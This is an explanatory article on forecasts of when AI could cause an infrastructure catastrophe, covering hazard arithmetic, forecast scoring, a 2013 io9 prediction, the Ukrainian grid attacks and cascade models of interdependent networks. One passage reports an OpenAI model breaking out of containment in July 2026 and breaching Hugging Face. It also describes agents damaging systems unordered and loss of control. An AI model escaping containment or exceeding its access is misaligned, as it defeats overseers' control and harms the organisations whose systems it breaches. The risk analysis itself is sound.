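# When could AI cause an infrastructure catastrophe? The forecasts and their track record

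## What these forecasts predict and how to read them

Computers control much of the equipment that delivers electricity and water, moves money, carries calls and keeps hospitals open. Since at least 2013, journalists, researchers and professional forecasters have tried to predict when artificial intelligence could first cause a disaster through those systems, and their dates differ by decades. Gizmodo's *How Much Longer Before Our First AI Catastrophe?* (2013) put the danger in the 2040s. In October 2026, Tech Times UK's *AI Companies Reportedly Expect a Major Disaster Within 12 Months* reported second-hand an insider's account that some AI executives expect a disaster within a year.

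Some of that spread is real disagreement. A good deal of it, though, comes from people answering different questions under the same heading.

### What counts as an infrastructure catastrophe

Critical infrastructure means, roughly, the systems a society cannot do without for long. Since 2001, the U.S. Code's *Critical infrastructures protection* has defined it as systems and assets, "physical or virtual", whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy or public health. The EU's directive on critical entities instead counts any asset, network or system that an essential service needs. Both definitions cover payments networks as well as dams.

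Physical harm mostly happens through operational technology, the computers and controllers that run turbines, valves and switches. An intruder who reached the controllers that dose a water company's chlorine could poison people, while one who reached only its billing system would be a nuisance.

An AI-driven catastrophe is an event that passes a stated threshold of deaths or losses and would not have happened without AI playing a substantial part. Forecasters set that threshold very differently, so two forecasts with the same date can predict events of very different severity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, set it at 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, while MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* gave more than a million deaths, or more than $100 billion, as examples of catastrophic harm. A blackout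 that killed 5,000 people and cost $20 billion would pass the Institute's threshold but fall short of both of MIT's figures.

### Three routes to a disaster

The simplest route to catastrophe is a mistake by an AI system that helps run infrastructure. The Oxford philosopher Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, lists blackouts and hospital shutdowns as possible results. Bales adds that accidents happen without AI too, so AI makes matters worse only if it does more accidental harm than whatever it replaced. That could happen if operators buy a cheap system even though it makes more mistakes than the people it replaces. It could also happen with a system that makes fewer mistakes, if so much depends on it that one failure brings down everything connected to it, which engineers call a cascading failure.

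A disaster could also start with an attack in which people use AI to find weaknesses in software, write malicious code or trick an employee into handing over a password. This could happen even if the operator had not adopted any AI. For a sense of scale, Bales cites WannaCry, an attack that cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. That is only about a thousandth of the $100 billion in the surveys. The AI abilities relevant to such attacks are growing, as *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reported in October.

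An AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks by itself, might also break into or disable a system while pursuing some other goal, without anyone ordering the damage. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) mentions an OpenAI model that broke out of its containment in July 2026 and breached Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. This is only a partial precedent. It shows that an agent can break into a real company's systems, but not whether one could cause a catastrophe, because no power grid or hospital was involved.

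The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction, placing cyberattacks under malicious use and both unreliability and loss of control under malfunctions. These categories can overlap, since an attacker's agent might go well beyond its orders, but separating them matters for forecasting dates because each route to disaster depends on different conditions. Errors become dangerous as operators hand over control. Attacks depend on what models can do, who can get hold of them and how well the targets defend themselves. Damage that no one ordered depends on how much freedom and access people give to agents. A forecaster who considers only one route could be right about it and still badly wrong about the date of the first disaster, because another route could lead to one sooner.

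### Three dates that people confuse

A plausibility date is the time from which an event could realistically happen, so it can be correct even if the event never occurs. The 2013 article gives a plausibility date when it claims that infrastructure will be "susceptible" by the 2040s. It does not claim that a disaster will have happened by then. Bales argues similarly and compares the work to that of NASA, whose planners look for failures plausible enough to deserve attention without trying to prove that any of them will occur.

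The median date, when the event becomes more likely than not to have happened, usually comes later. Forecasters find it by looking for the year in which the cumulative probability, the chance that the event happens before a given date, reaches 50%. There may be no such year. Someone who puts the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe at 30% over the whole of the future has no median date, however worried they are about the next decade.

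Surveys often get round this by asking for a conditional median, which is the date by which the event has even odds of having happened, assuming that it happens within the period in question. That assumption matters a lot, and people can easily leave it out when they repeat the forecast. For instance, experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave a 62% chance by 2050 and a conditional median of 2035, which together imply a chance of roughly 31% by 2035, not 50%.

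Warnings make the dates even less clear. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) covered a statement by the cyber-security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The headline is about when attacks might come, but the sentence the article quotes from the agencies, "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months, not years", gives no date for an attack.

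### How "decades away" can fit with a risk next year

An invented example shows how far apart the numbers can drift. Suppose that the annual hazard of some disaster is 2%. The annual hazard is the chance that the event happens within one year, given that it has not happened before. Suppose also that it never changes. The chance of getting through one year safely is 0.98, the chance of getting through *n* years is 0.98 multiplied by itself *n* times, and the cumulative probability is whatever remains:

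chance within *n* years = 1 − 0.98ⁿ

| Years from now | Chance that the disaster has happened |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 24 | 38% |
| 34 | 50% |
| 50 | 64% |

If the risk is 2% every year, the median wait is about 34 years. A forecaster who believed this could truthfully tell a reporter that the disaster was "decades away" and still tell a grid operator to prepare for a 2% risk in the coming year, which is high for an event that might kill thousands of people.

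If a survey asked only about the next 24 years, the same forecaster would give a 38% chance. The conditional median comes after about ten and a half years, when the cumulative probability reaches half of that, or 19%. So the same belief can be reported as "34 years" or "about 11 years", depending on the wording of the question.

There is also little reason to think the hazard from AI stays constant, since the models and their uses keep changing. If the hazard were 0.1% a year for twelve years and 3.8% a year for the next twelve, the total risk over 24 years would again be 38%, but the risk in the first year would be a twentieth of what it is under a constant hazard. Estimating next year's risk therefore requires a separate forecast, because it can't be worked out from a figure for 2050.

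Counting past events is an unreliable way to estimate a probability as low as 2%. *WARNING* (2010), a paper on uncertainty in finance, uses the example of an event that happens once in 50 years on average, which gives a yearly probability *p* of 2%. With *T* = 50 years of records, the usual formula for the standard error, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*T*), gives about two percentage points, as large as the probability itself. Reducing the error to half a point would take nearly 800 years of data. The paper argues that this difficulty applies to pure counting, and that knowing how something works can reduce the uncertainty. For example, a coin toss looks random until someone controls it closely enough to make the coin land heads every time. Forecasters of AI disasters mostly have few or no past cases to count, so they reason from what models can do and how infrastructure fails, and the accuracy of their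 forecasts depends on the quality of that reasoning.

### Deciding whether a forecast came true

A forecasting question's resolution criteria are the written rules for what counts as a "Yes", and they can differ greatly from what the title suggests. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) covered critical infrastructure in the G20 countries and ran until July 2026. Its examples of sufficient disruption include a two-hour outage or losses above $1 million, and AI-written phishing emails could satisfy the requirement for AI. An event far too small for anyone to call a catastrophe would have met these requirements. But the attack also had to be attributed to a state and cause disruption in a listed country. If a criminal gang with no ties to a state had used AI to shut down every hospital in Germany,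 the answer would still have been "No". It would also have been "No" for a state attack whose damage stayed within Spain or Poland, which are not on the question's list.

Once the rules have settled the outcome, the most common measure of accuracy is the Brier score. Glenn Brier of the U.S. Weather Bureau proposed it for rain forecasts. In its usual modern form, the score is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. For a forecast of 10%:

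- the event does not happen: (0.10 − 0)² = 0.01
- the event happens: (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added up the squared gaps between forecast and outcome for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so his scale ran from 0 to 2, where today's runs from 0 to 1. He wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by "hedging", that is, by forecasting something other than what they believed. If the true chance is *p* and the forecaster states *f*, the average score on today's scale is (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The forecaster can't control the second term, and the first is smallest when *f* equals *p*, so forecasters get the best score on average by stating what they believe.

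*WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research*, a guide from the World Meteorological Organization, notes that a single probability forecast is difficult to verify and that the usual approach is to check a whole set. If a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance and it happens, the forecast may have been bad, or this may have been the one time in ten. A single outcome can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%.

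A single outcome is still evidence about a forecast, but when disasters are rare, a year with one is much stronger evidence than a year without one. Suppose one forecaster puts the annual chance of a disaster at 2% and another puts it at 10%. A year without a disaster favours the lower figure by only about 1.09 to 1 (0.98 to 0.90), and ten such years favour it by about 2.3 to 1. A single disaster favours the higher figure by 5 to 1, and it would take about nineteen years without a disaster to cancel that out. A long period without a disaster is therefore weaker evidence against an alarming forecast than people tend to assume.

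The rarer the event, the easier it is to get a good Brier score without any skill, as the WMO guide points out. If the true hazard is 2% a year, a forecaster who always says 2% will average 0.0196, and one who always says 0% will average 0.0200. Their scores wouldn't distinguish them over any realistic number of years, although they would give a grid operator entirely different advice.

Public judgment tends to favor forecasters who predict disaster, because people look back at forecasts mainly after something terrible has happened. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) explains that if only the disasters count, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy". A fair evaluation has to include forecasts of disasters that never happened.

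### The kinds of forecast

How much of this applies to a forecast depends on who made it and how. Journalism typically gives one writer's judgment, with a rough date and no probability. In an expert canvass, specialists answer a broad question, often with just a yes or no, and explain their answers. Those who reply may not be typical of their field. A survey puts the same numerical question to many respondents and reports the median answer, so the result depends heavily on the exact wording. Forecasting tournaments also score the participants, who often include superforecasters, people chosen for their unusually accurate records on earlier questions. Crowd questions like RAND's pool the estimates of whoever takes part. They usually cover months rather than decades, and they have resolution criteria and a closing date.

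Warnings are the hardest to use because, without a probability, a threshold or a rule for settling the matter, nobody can judge afterwards how good they were. Some are public, such as the open letter with more than 100 signatories that CBS News covered in *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window" to defend against AI cyber threats*. Others are private and become known through a single unnamed insider, like those from the executives in the Tech Times UK story. The people who give these warnings may well know things that no survey respondent does.

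## A 2013 article that put the first AI catastrophe in the 2040s

In spring 2013 io9, a science and science-fiction site that is now part of Gizmodo, published an article titled "How Much Longer Before Our First AI Catastrophe?" The writer thought the catastrophe was "still several decades off" because infrastructure was not yet integrated enough for anything really terrible to happen. The writer expected the world to be susceptible to one by the 2040s, "if not sooner".

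The article was popular journalism, and it would be unfair to hold it to the standard of an engineering study. But it has an advantage over many later forecasts because it gave a reason for the long wait, one that concerned power stations and networks rather than how clever AI would become. Since 2013 those networks have failed often enough, and engineers have investigated the failures closely enough, to show whether the reason was a good one.

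### The case for a long wait

The article is about "weak" or narrow AI, meaning systems that match or beat people at one kind of task and can do little else. The writer separates this from the Singularity, a hypothetical point at which a general AI begins to improve itself and people lose control for good. A disaster before then would be containable, "but just barely". The reasoning comes down to roughly this:

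1. Narrow AI can cause a catastrophe only where infrastructure is digital and interconnected.
2. The infrastructure of 2013 was not connected enough, and would need a few decades to get there.
3. Once it is, narrow AI will act too fast for people to intervene, and will make mistakes that nobody can foresee.

The writer illustrates the unforeseeable mistakes with Watson, the IBM computer that beat the best players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Asked to name an American city from a clue about its airports, Watson answered "Toronto". David Ferrucci, who led the project, said he did not know why it got some questions right and others wrong. The writer worried that a system with the same lack of common sense might one day run something important.

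The example of speed is the "flash crash" of May 2010. Trading programs were buying and selling shares in thousandths of a second, and at one point that afternoon the Dow Jones index was down about 1,000 points, or 9%. It recovered some 600 points within twenty minutes. American regulators concluded that the programs had made the fall worse by selling aggressively and then pulling out of the market. About $1 trillion in share value disappeared for a few minutes. That is ten times the $100 billion threshold in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, so a threshold in dollars is not much use without a rule on whether temporary losses count.

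The writer doesn't explain how these premises lead to the 2040s. The closest thing to a calculation is an aside about robots that share instructions over their own network, which the writer thought could do serious damage in "another 30 to 40 years", or between 2043 and 2053. The writer gives no measure of how connected infrastructure was in 2013, no rate of growth, and no level of connection at which the danger begins. Stuart Armstrong, an Oxford philosopher, has proposed a framework for assessing AI predictions that considers the type of argument supporting each one. Here the writer extrapolates without numbers, arguing that systems are becoming more connected and so will at some point be too connected. That could be right, but it gives no basis for predicting the decade.

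The article doesn't set a threshold for what counts as a catastrophe either. The possible disasters it lists range from misdirected vehicles to a worldwide economic collapse, and the writer ends by hoping that the first one will be "relatively minor in scope".

A bigger problem is that the article's main examples had already happened. In November 1988, Robert Morris, a Cornell student, released a program meant to measure the size of the internet. It copied itself onto thousands of computers and disrupted them for days. Stuxnet, a computer virus that the article attributes to the United States, had already infected the software that ran centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site. The site had no internet connection, and by the usual account the virus arrived on USB sticks, so being offline had not protected even closely guarded equipment.

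The writer could fairly reply that these events were small or brief, and that much more would depend on the machines by the 2040s. Some members of a computer-security forum were not persuaded when they discussed Gizmodo's article on 1 April 2013. One objected that "a few decades aren't needed", since the internet was already full of security holes and people could no longer cope without it. Another recalled the panic over the Millennium Bug, which had caused very little trouble.

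### What failed between 2015 and 2025

The article says that by the 2040s power systems "could be vulnerable to errors and deliberate attacks". They proved vulnerable to deliberate attacks less than three years after it appeared. On 23 December 2015, attackers hit three regional electricity companies in Ukraine within half an hour and cut off about 225,000 customers. *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from the U.S. cyber-security agency CISA based on interviews with the companies' staff, describes several people remotely operating the breakers, the switches that disconnect part of a grid. The intruders opened them with the companies' own remote-access tools. The U.S. government blames Russian state hackers.

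*Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the security-training organisation SANS and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing information on threats, reconstructs the attack. The attackers emailed infected Word and Excel files to office staff, who had to click a button to let the malicious code run. They stole passwords from the office network and used them to enter the control network, which apparently did not require a second proof of identity. They may have spent six months or more learning their way around. After opening the breakers, they erased computers and flooded a call centre with thousands of calls so that customers could not report the outage. The attackers caused the blackout by using the control systems more or less as an operator would, and the malicious software could not have caused it by itself.

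The companies returned the grid to manual operation and restored power within hours. SANS and E-ISAC rate the effect on the power system as low because few of Ukraine's consumers lost power and the outage was short, though the companies probably saw the effect as critical.

The second attack on the Ukrainian grid came just before midnight on 17 December 2016, at a substation outside Kyiv. It cut about a fifth of the city's power consumption at that hour and lasted a little over an hour. This time a program called Industroyer could send commands to the breakers by itself. That is closer to the runaway code in the article, but the program followed fixed instructions that people had written. The security firm Dragos later concluded that the attackers had hoped to physically damage equipment when the operators switched the grid back on, which could have caused an outage of weeks or months.

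NotPetya, in June 2017, was far more expensive. The attackers hid it in an update to accounting software that businesses in Ukraine used for their taxes, and it then spread by itself from computer to computer, making their data unreadable. It hit Ukrainian ministries, banks, metro systems and electricity firms, and then companies in Germany, France, the United States and elsewhere. A White House estimate put the damage at about $10 billion. Much of it fell on multinational companies such as the shipping line Maersk, which were probably not the target. The article's writer had rightly warned that the downstream effects of self-copying code are hard to predict, although NotPetya was not AI.

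The next two failures were accidents. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty file, which referred to a twenty-first piece of data when the software had supplied only twenty. The file crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, including some in airports, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand. Parametrix, an insurance firm, estimated the direct cost to the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. The cause was an ordinary programming error, not the machine learning that CrowdStrike uses to detect intruders.

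The other accident happened at Amazon's cloud-computing business on 20 October 2025. More than one copy of a program that keeps internet addresses up to date was running. One copy put an old list into use just as another was deleting old lists, which left a database that many other services relied on without an address. Banking apps, messaging services and company websites around the world failed for parts of the day. The risk-modelling firm CyberCube put the insured losses at no more than $581 million, though most of the affected firms would not have been insured for all their losses.

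The Iberian blackout happened between those two accidents and involved neither hackers nor a software update. At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, summarises an investigation by 49 experts. They found many interacting causes, including grid oscillations, gaps in voltage control and the sudden disconnection of generators in Spain. As generators disconnected, the voltage rose and more generators disconnected. The cascade took about 90 seconds, according to the trade publication Digital Substation, while restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. Spain's main employers' association estimated the cost at €1.6 billion. News reports linked a handful of deaths to the blackout, but such counts can miss deaths that show up only later in mortality statistics.

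AI is not among the known causes of any of these failures. The Amazon case is the most arguable, because nobody gave the order that caused the damage, and the article's definition is loose enough to include "super-sophisticated" algorithms that run amok. But most people would not have called a program that updates addresses AI, even in 2013.

The failures also show that "connected" can mean different things. In Ukraine, it meant that someone far away could operate a switch. In the CrowdStrike failure, millions of largely unrelated computers failed together because they ran the same product. The Spanish generators were connected through the power grid, so cutting every internet cable in the country would not have separated them. The writer treats connection as a single quantity that rises every year until it becomes dangerous. It would be more useful to know which connections allow a small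 failure to become a large one.

### How a failure passes back and forth

The best-known theoretical answer comes from physics. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) examines what happens when two networks depend on each other, such as power stations and the computers that control them, which run on the stations' electricity. The paper appeared in *Nature* in 2010 and strongly influenced how researchers think about infrastructure.

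The model has two networks of the same size, each with its links placed at random. Every node (a power station, say) depends on exactly one node in the other network, which depends on it in return. A node works only if its partner works and if it still has a path to the main body of its own network. The researchers then let failures run their course:

1. Some power stations fail at random, and the computers that depend on them fail too.
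2. The loss of those stations leaves others cut off from the main grid. These fail, and so do their computers.
3. The loss of those computers cuts off further computers, which takes down further power stations.
4. This goes on until a round passes with no new failures.

*Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), a separate paper with a nearly identical title, has a small worked example in which losing one power station blacks out more than half of the system.

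A single random network has a large connected core as long as its nodes average more than one link each. Two interdependent networks of this type need an average of about 2.46 links per node. (The paper's abstract gives 2.445, but the derivation gives 2.4554.) This difference changes how the system collapses.

Let *k* be the average number of links per node, *p* the share of nodes that survive the initial damage, and *P* the share still working at the end. For one network,

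*P* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kP*))

and for two interdependent networks with the same *k*, the equations of Buldyrev and colleagues reduce to

*P* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kP*))²

The part in brackets is the chance that a surviving node still has a path to the core. With two networks, the node and its partner must both have one, so the chance counts twice. With an average of four links per node, the equations give these results:

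| Nodes that fail at the start | Still working at the end, one network | Still working at the end, two interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 40% | 53% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% |

The two columns are close at first. As the initial damage increases, a single network declines gradually and reaches zero only when three quarters of its nodes have failed at the start. The interdependent pair still has nearly a third of its nodes working when the initial damage is just under 38.6%, but none when it is just over. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review of this research, describes the same contrast between a continuous change and an abrupt one.

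The square in the second equation makes the collapse abrupt. When *P* is small, the right-hand side of the first equation shrinks in proportion to *P*, so a small core can survive. The right-hand side of the second shrinks in proportion to *P*², which is much smaller, so a small core loses nodes every round until none are left. An operator watching such a system would see it get worse at a fairly steady rate, with no obvious sign that the next few failures would make it collapse.

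Buldyrev and colleagues also found that hubs, the few nodes with very many links, stop protecting networks from random failures once the networks depend on each other. A single network with hubs usually survives random failures well because they rarely hit the hubs. When networks depend on each other, a hub may rely on a poorly connected node in the other network and fail along with it.

The model supports only half of the io9 article's claim, because dependence between the networks makes collapse easier but links within each network make it harder. When the average node has eight links instead of four, the interdependent pair collapses only if about 69% or more of its nodes fail at the start. So a society that keeps adding connections could become more or less fragile, depending on where it adds them.

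### Why real grids behave differently

When a power line fails, the power it was carrying moves at once to other routes and may overload a line hundreds of miles away. In many network models, by contrast, failure spreads from a node to its neighbours.

Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, tested how much this matters. Topological models use only the map of which nodes connect to which. The engineers modeled the loss of up to ten substations or other nodes in each of 40 areas of the eastern U.S. grid, choosing them either at random or in the order a clever attacker might. They measured the damage both by counting how many generators each node could still reach on the map and by simulating how the power would flow and which lines would overload.

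The measures showed similar trends when averaged over many runs, but they agreed poorly on individual runs, with a correlation of 0.48 (1 would be perfect agreement). The map often understated the damage. In the simulation, many failures that cut off less than a tenth of the connections led to very large blackouts.

An earlier topological study had concluded that attacks on lightly used parts of the American grid could do disproportionate harm, which alarmed people in government and the press. Hines and colleagues found the reverse. Disabling the ten busiest nodes blacked out 72% of an area on average, compared with 20% for ten random nodes and 5% for the ten least busy. A grid company that relied on the earlier study might have protected the wrong substations.

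Their paper tests models of a single grid, so it doesn't directly refute the claim that two interdependent networks are more fragile than one. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014) examined that claim in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*. They paired a 2,383-node model of the Polish grid with a communications network of roughly the same shape, then disabled 5% of the nodes and varied how many parts of the grid were linked to the communications network.

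In a topological model like that of Buldyrev and colleagues, every added link between the power and communications networks made the grid less robust. The results reversed once the simulation included the flow of power and let the control centre use the communications network to detect an overloaded line and reduce supply or demand before the line failed. The grid was then most robust with every node linked, both when batteries kept the communications running and when local power cuts knocked out some of them. Links did harm only in a third version, in which generators and customers lost their connection to the grid the moment their communications failed. Korkali and colleagues call that version unrealistic and say it departs from the industry's design standards.

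This is a strong objection to the idea that more connection means more danger from accidents. It is weaker for attacks, because Korkali and colleagues simulated random failures, and an attacker chooses what to break. The intruders in Ukraine in 2015 used the control links to open the breakers. They also scheduled the companies' backup power supplies to switch off, according to CISA, and destroyed the software in devices that let the control centres communicate with substations. In effect, they made a grid that resembled the safer versions of the simulation more like the dangerous one. Customers avoided a longer outage because staff could still operate the equipment by hand, which none of these models includes.

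*Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) studies networks that can pass excess load to one another, as neighbouring power grids do. Isolation best protects a network against small cascades. A certain number of connections to its neighbour reduces the largest cascades but makes small failures more frequent. If the main concern is catastrophes, a moderately connected grid may therefore be preferable to an isolated one.

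The Iberian blackout fits this mixed picture. Problems in one part of the Spanish grid cut power across all of mainland Spain and Portugal, which could not have happened with separate local grids. But apart from a small area of south-west France, the rest of Europe was almost unaffected, and electricity sent over the connections with France and Morocco shortened the blackout by helping to restart the Spanish system.

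### Which premise failed

The article's weakest claim turned out to be the one about infrastructure at the time. In 2013 or very soon afterwards, infrastructure was already connected enough for a remote attacker to cut power in three regions at once and for one piece of malicious code to do $10 billion of damage across several continents.

None of the failures from 2015 to 2025 cost anywhere near $100 billion, and NotPetya, the most expensive, cost only a tenth of that. But the Kyiv attack of 2016 makes it hard to defend the article by saying that infrastructure was connected enough for expensive trouble but still not for "something really terrible". If Dragos is right, the attackers were trying to cause an outage of weeks or months in midwinter, and they failed partly because of a mistake in their own code, which more connections would not have corrected. In 2025, two countries lost all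 their electricity although nobody was trying to cause an outage.

None of these events involved AI. The writer assumed that dangerous AI would arrive before infrastructure was vulnerable to attack, and so based the date on the infrastructure. Instead, the vulnerable infrastructure came first, and for most of the following decade no AI had both the ability and the access to do it serious harm. The hacking ability that AI models had gained by 2026 is therefore a better guide to when a disaster becomes possible than the number of substations online. The 2040s could still be the right decade, but only by luck, because the reason given for it was wrong.

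The premise that a catastrophe needs connected infrastructure is only partly right. Stuxnet did not need an internet connection, but it did need computers controlling the centrifuges. The premise about speed has held up best. Investigators needed nearly eleven months to explain fully what had happened to the Spanish grid in 90 seconds, and CrowdStrike's response, which took 78 minutes, came far too late for the computers that had already crashed. But ordinary automation already leaves people no time to react, so AI adds to the danger mainly where it makes decisions that simpler programs could not.

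As worded, the article's forecast cannot be proved wrong. It gives the 2040s only as the date when a disaster becomes plausible, so it can be right even if none ever comes, and "if not sooner" covers one that comes early, such as in 2030. Someone defending the article could also choose a convenient definition of AI and size of disaster after the event.

But the phrase qualifies only the sentence it is in. The claim that a catastrophe is "still several decades off" is separate, and it can be wrong. If "several decades" means at least two, an AI-driven catastrophe before about 2033 would refute it. Reaching 2033 without one would support it only slightly, because years without a disaster are weak evidence when disasters are rare.

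The writer could have made the whole forecast testable by giving a probability, for instance a 5% chance that by the end of 2032 an AI system would cause an infrastructure failure that killed at least 50 people. Readers could then have compared it with other people's forecasts, and someone could have scored it in 2033.

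## Expert predictions of a major cyberattack by 2025

Less than a year after the io9 article, Elon University and the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked a large group of experts whether a major cyberattack would seriously harm a country by 2025. This question did have a threshold and a deadline, and the deadline has passed. It concerned much of the same infrastructure, though it was not about AI.

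### What Pew asked

Pew Research Center's *Cyber Attacks Likely to Increase* (2014) asked whether, by 2025, a major cyberattack would "have caused widespread harm to a nation's security" and to its "capacity to defend itself and its people". It defined widespread harm as "significant loss of life", or property losses, damage or theft "at the levels of tens of billions of dollars". Of the 1,642 people who answered, 61% said yes and 39% said no.

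Pew and Elon invited more than 12,000 people, drawn from experts in earlier rounds, email lists for internet researchers, and Pew's own mailing list. About a fifth of them answered at least one of the eight questions between November 2013 and January 2014. According to Pew Research Center's *About this report and survey* (2014), 84% were based in North America. The largest group, 33%, described themselves as "other", while 19% chose research scientist and 8% technology developer or administrator. The breakdown has no category for security specialists. Pew called the exercise a canvassing rather than a survey, and warned that the results describe only the people who replied.

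The 61% is the share of respondents who answered yes, not a probability. Someone who thought the chance was 51% and someone who was certain would both have answered yes. The group's average probability could have been as low as about 31%, if those who answered yes were barely convinced and those who answered no were certain, or as high as about 80%, if those who answered yes were certain and those who answered no were wavering.

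Some of the written answers also fit poorly with the votes. Justin Reich, a Harvard researcher, voted yes but argued that the fear of retaliation would continue to deter attacks, as it had with nuclear weapons. Tim Bray, a software developer, voted no because he doubted that states would successfully attack each other, but he expected devastating attacks on companies and "perhaps whole economies". Paul Saffo, a Silicon Valley forecaster, wanted to be able to answer "Maybe".

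People who voted yes mostly argued that banking, power and transport had come to depend on an internet whose designers had not put security first, and that Stuxnet had shown governments would use the cyberweapons they built. Stewart Baker, a Washington lawyer, thought attacks on power grids made good sense for a weaker country because they were effective and easy to deny.

Those who voted no said that security was improving, that fear of retaliation would restrain governments, or that people with something to sell were exaggerating the threat. Karl Fogel, a software consultant, expected that people would still be able to run physical systems by hand, which is how the Ukrainian electricity companies restored power in 2015. David Clark of MIT argued that the states able to mount such an attack had no motive, while terrorists who might have the motive lacked the skills. Hal Varian, Google's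 chief economist, compared the threshold with the cost of hurricanes, which for most had been around $20 billion, and thought an attack would have to keep systems down for several days to match that.

### Whether it came true

NotPetya, the 2017 attack that spread from Ukrainian tax software, is the strongest candidate. Government Executive's *White House Threatens 'Consequences' for 2017 Russian Cyberattack* (2018) reported that the White House called it "the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history" and described it as part of a Russian effort to destabilise Ukraine. That fits the part of the question about a nation's security better than any other expensive attack of the period. But the White House put the damage at $10 billion, and "tens of billions" normally means at least $20 billion.

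WannaCry had spread a month earlier. Eling's *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* cites an estimate of around $8 billion in losses and describes cancelled surgeries and delayed trains. No cyberattack before the deadline is publicly known to have killed people in large numbers, so on the plainest reading of the question, the 39% who answered no were right.

Other readings give other answers:

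| How to read the question | Strongest candidate | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| One attack from 2014 to 2025 that cost at least $20 billion | NotPetya, $10 billion | No |
| The same, with "tens of billions" starting at $10 billion | NotPetya, $10 billion | Barely yes |
| One attack at any time, whatever it did to national security | MyDoom (2004), about $38 billion | Yes |
| All the attacks on one country in a year, added together | United States in 2016, $57–109 billion | Yes |
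| One accident from 2014 to 2025 that cost at least $20 billion | CrowdStrike, $1.7–5.4 billion | No |

The Loop's *Surprising stats the worst economic losses from cyber catastrophes* puts the cost of MyDoom, a 2004 email worm, at $66.6 billion after adjusting for inflation, or about $38 billion in 2004 dollars. It gives a similar figure for SoBig, a worm from 2003. Hardly anyone answering Pew's question in 2013 would have counted attacks that old, although its wording, whether an attack would "have caused" the harm by 2025, technically allows them. Still, if the estimates are right, an attack had passed Pew's financial threshold ten years earlier without leaving any country less able to defend itself, so the threshold is a poor measure of the harm in the question.

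The loss estimates may well be wrong, though. *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) collected 93 estimates for 24 large cyber events since 1998 and found that many came from popular articles listing the worst viruses ever. Ten of the events had only one estimate or several identical ones. Even the $10 billion figure for NotPetya is uncertain. Johansmeyer, who studies cyber insurance at the University of Kent, once put the loss at $8 billion in an off-the-cuff remark at a conference, and at that figure NotPetya would not qualify even under the looser reading. Bill Woodcock, who ran an internet infrastructure organisation, had told Pew that such losses are always hard to calculate and attribute.

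The yearly total comes from the Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy*, which covers theft of trade secrets as well as disruption. Jeremy Epstein, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, had expected something like this, with damage in the billions building up slowly and people accepting it as another cost of doing business. A question about "a major cyber attack" would not capture such gradual losses, however large.

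Joel Halpern, an engineer at Ericsson, thought an accident was more likely than an attack to cause tens of billions of dollars in damage. CrowdStrike's faulty update is the strongest evidence for this view, but by every published estimate it cost less than NotPetya. Varian's comparison has held up better. *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost* (2026) estimates inflation-adjusted losses from all cyber catastrophes since 1998 at about $350 billion, compared with $635.8 billion from natural disasters in 2024 alone.

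### The World Economic Forum's two-year forecast

In January 2023 the World Economic Forum, which hosts the annual Davos meeting of political and business leaders, published a much more urgent forecast in its *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2023*. The Forum and the consulting firm Accenture had asked how likely geopolitical instability was to cause a "far-reaching, catastrophic cyber event in the next two years". Among security leaders, 93% chose "moderately likely" or "very likely", as did 86% of business leaders.

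The only other choice was "not very likely", and fewer than half of either group picked "very likely". A respondent who put the chance of a catastrophe at 20% could reasonably have called it moderately likely, as could one who put it at 60%. The survey had 117 responses, from Accenture's clients and the Forum's networks, and the report gives no threshold for "catastrophic".

The finding became stronger as the Forum repeated it. The report's summary says that 91% of all respondents thought such an event "at least somewhat likely". The press release, *Geopolitical Instability Raises Threat of 'Catastrophic Cyberattack in Next Two Years'* (2023), says "likely" and credits the findings to more than 300 experts and executives, a count that includes workshop and interview participants. Someone who read only the press release would have concluded that nearly all of several hundred experts thought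 a catastrophe more likely than not, although the survey never asked them whether it was.

Four large events followed before the two years were up. Johansmeyer, in *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend*, lists them:

- MOVEit, a file-transfer program that criminals exploited in 2023 to steal data from its users
- Change Healthcare, an American company that processes medical payments
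- CDK, whose software American car dealers rely on
- CrowdStrike

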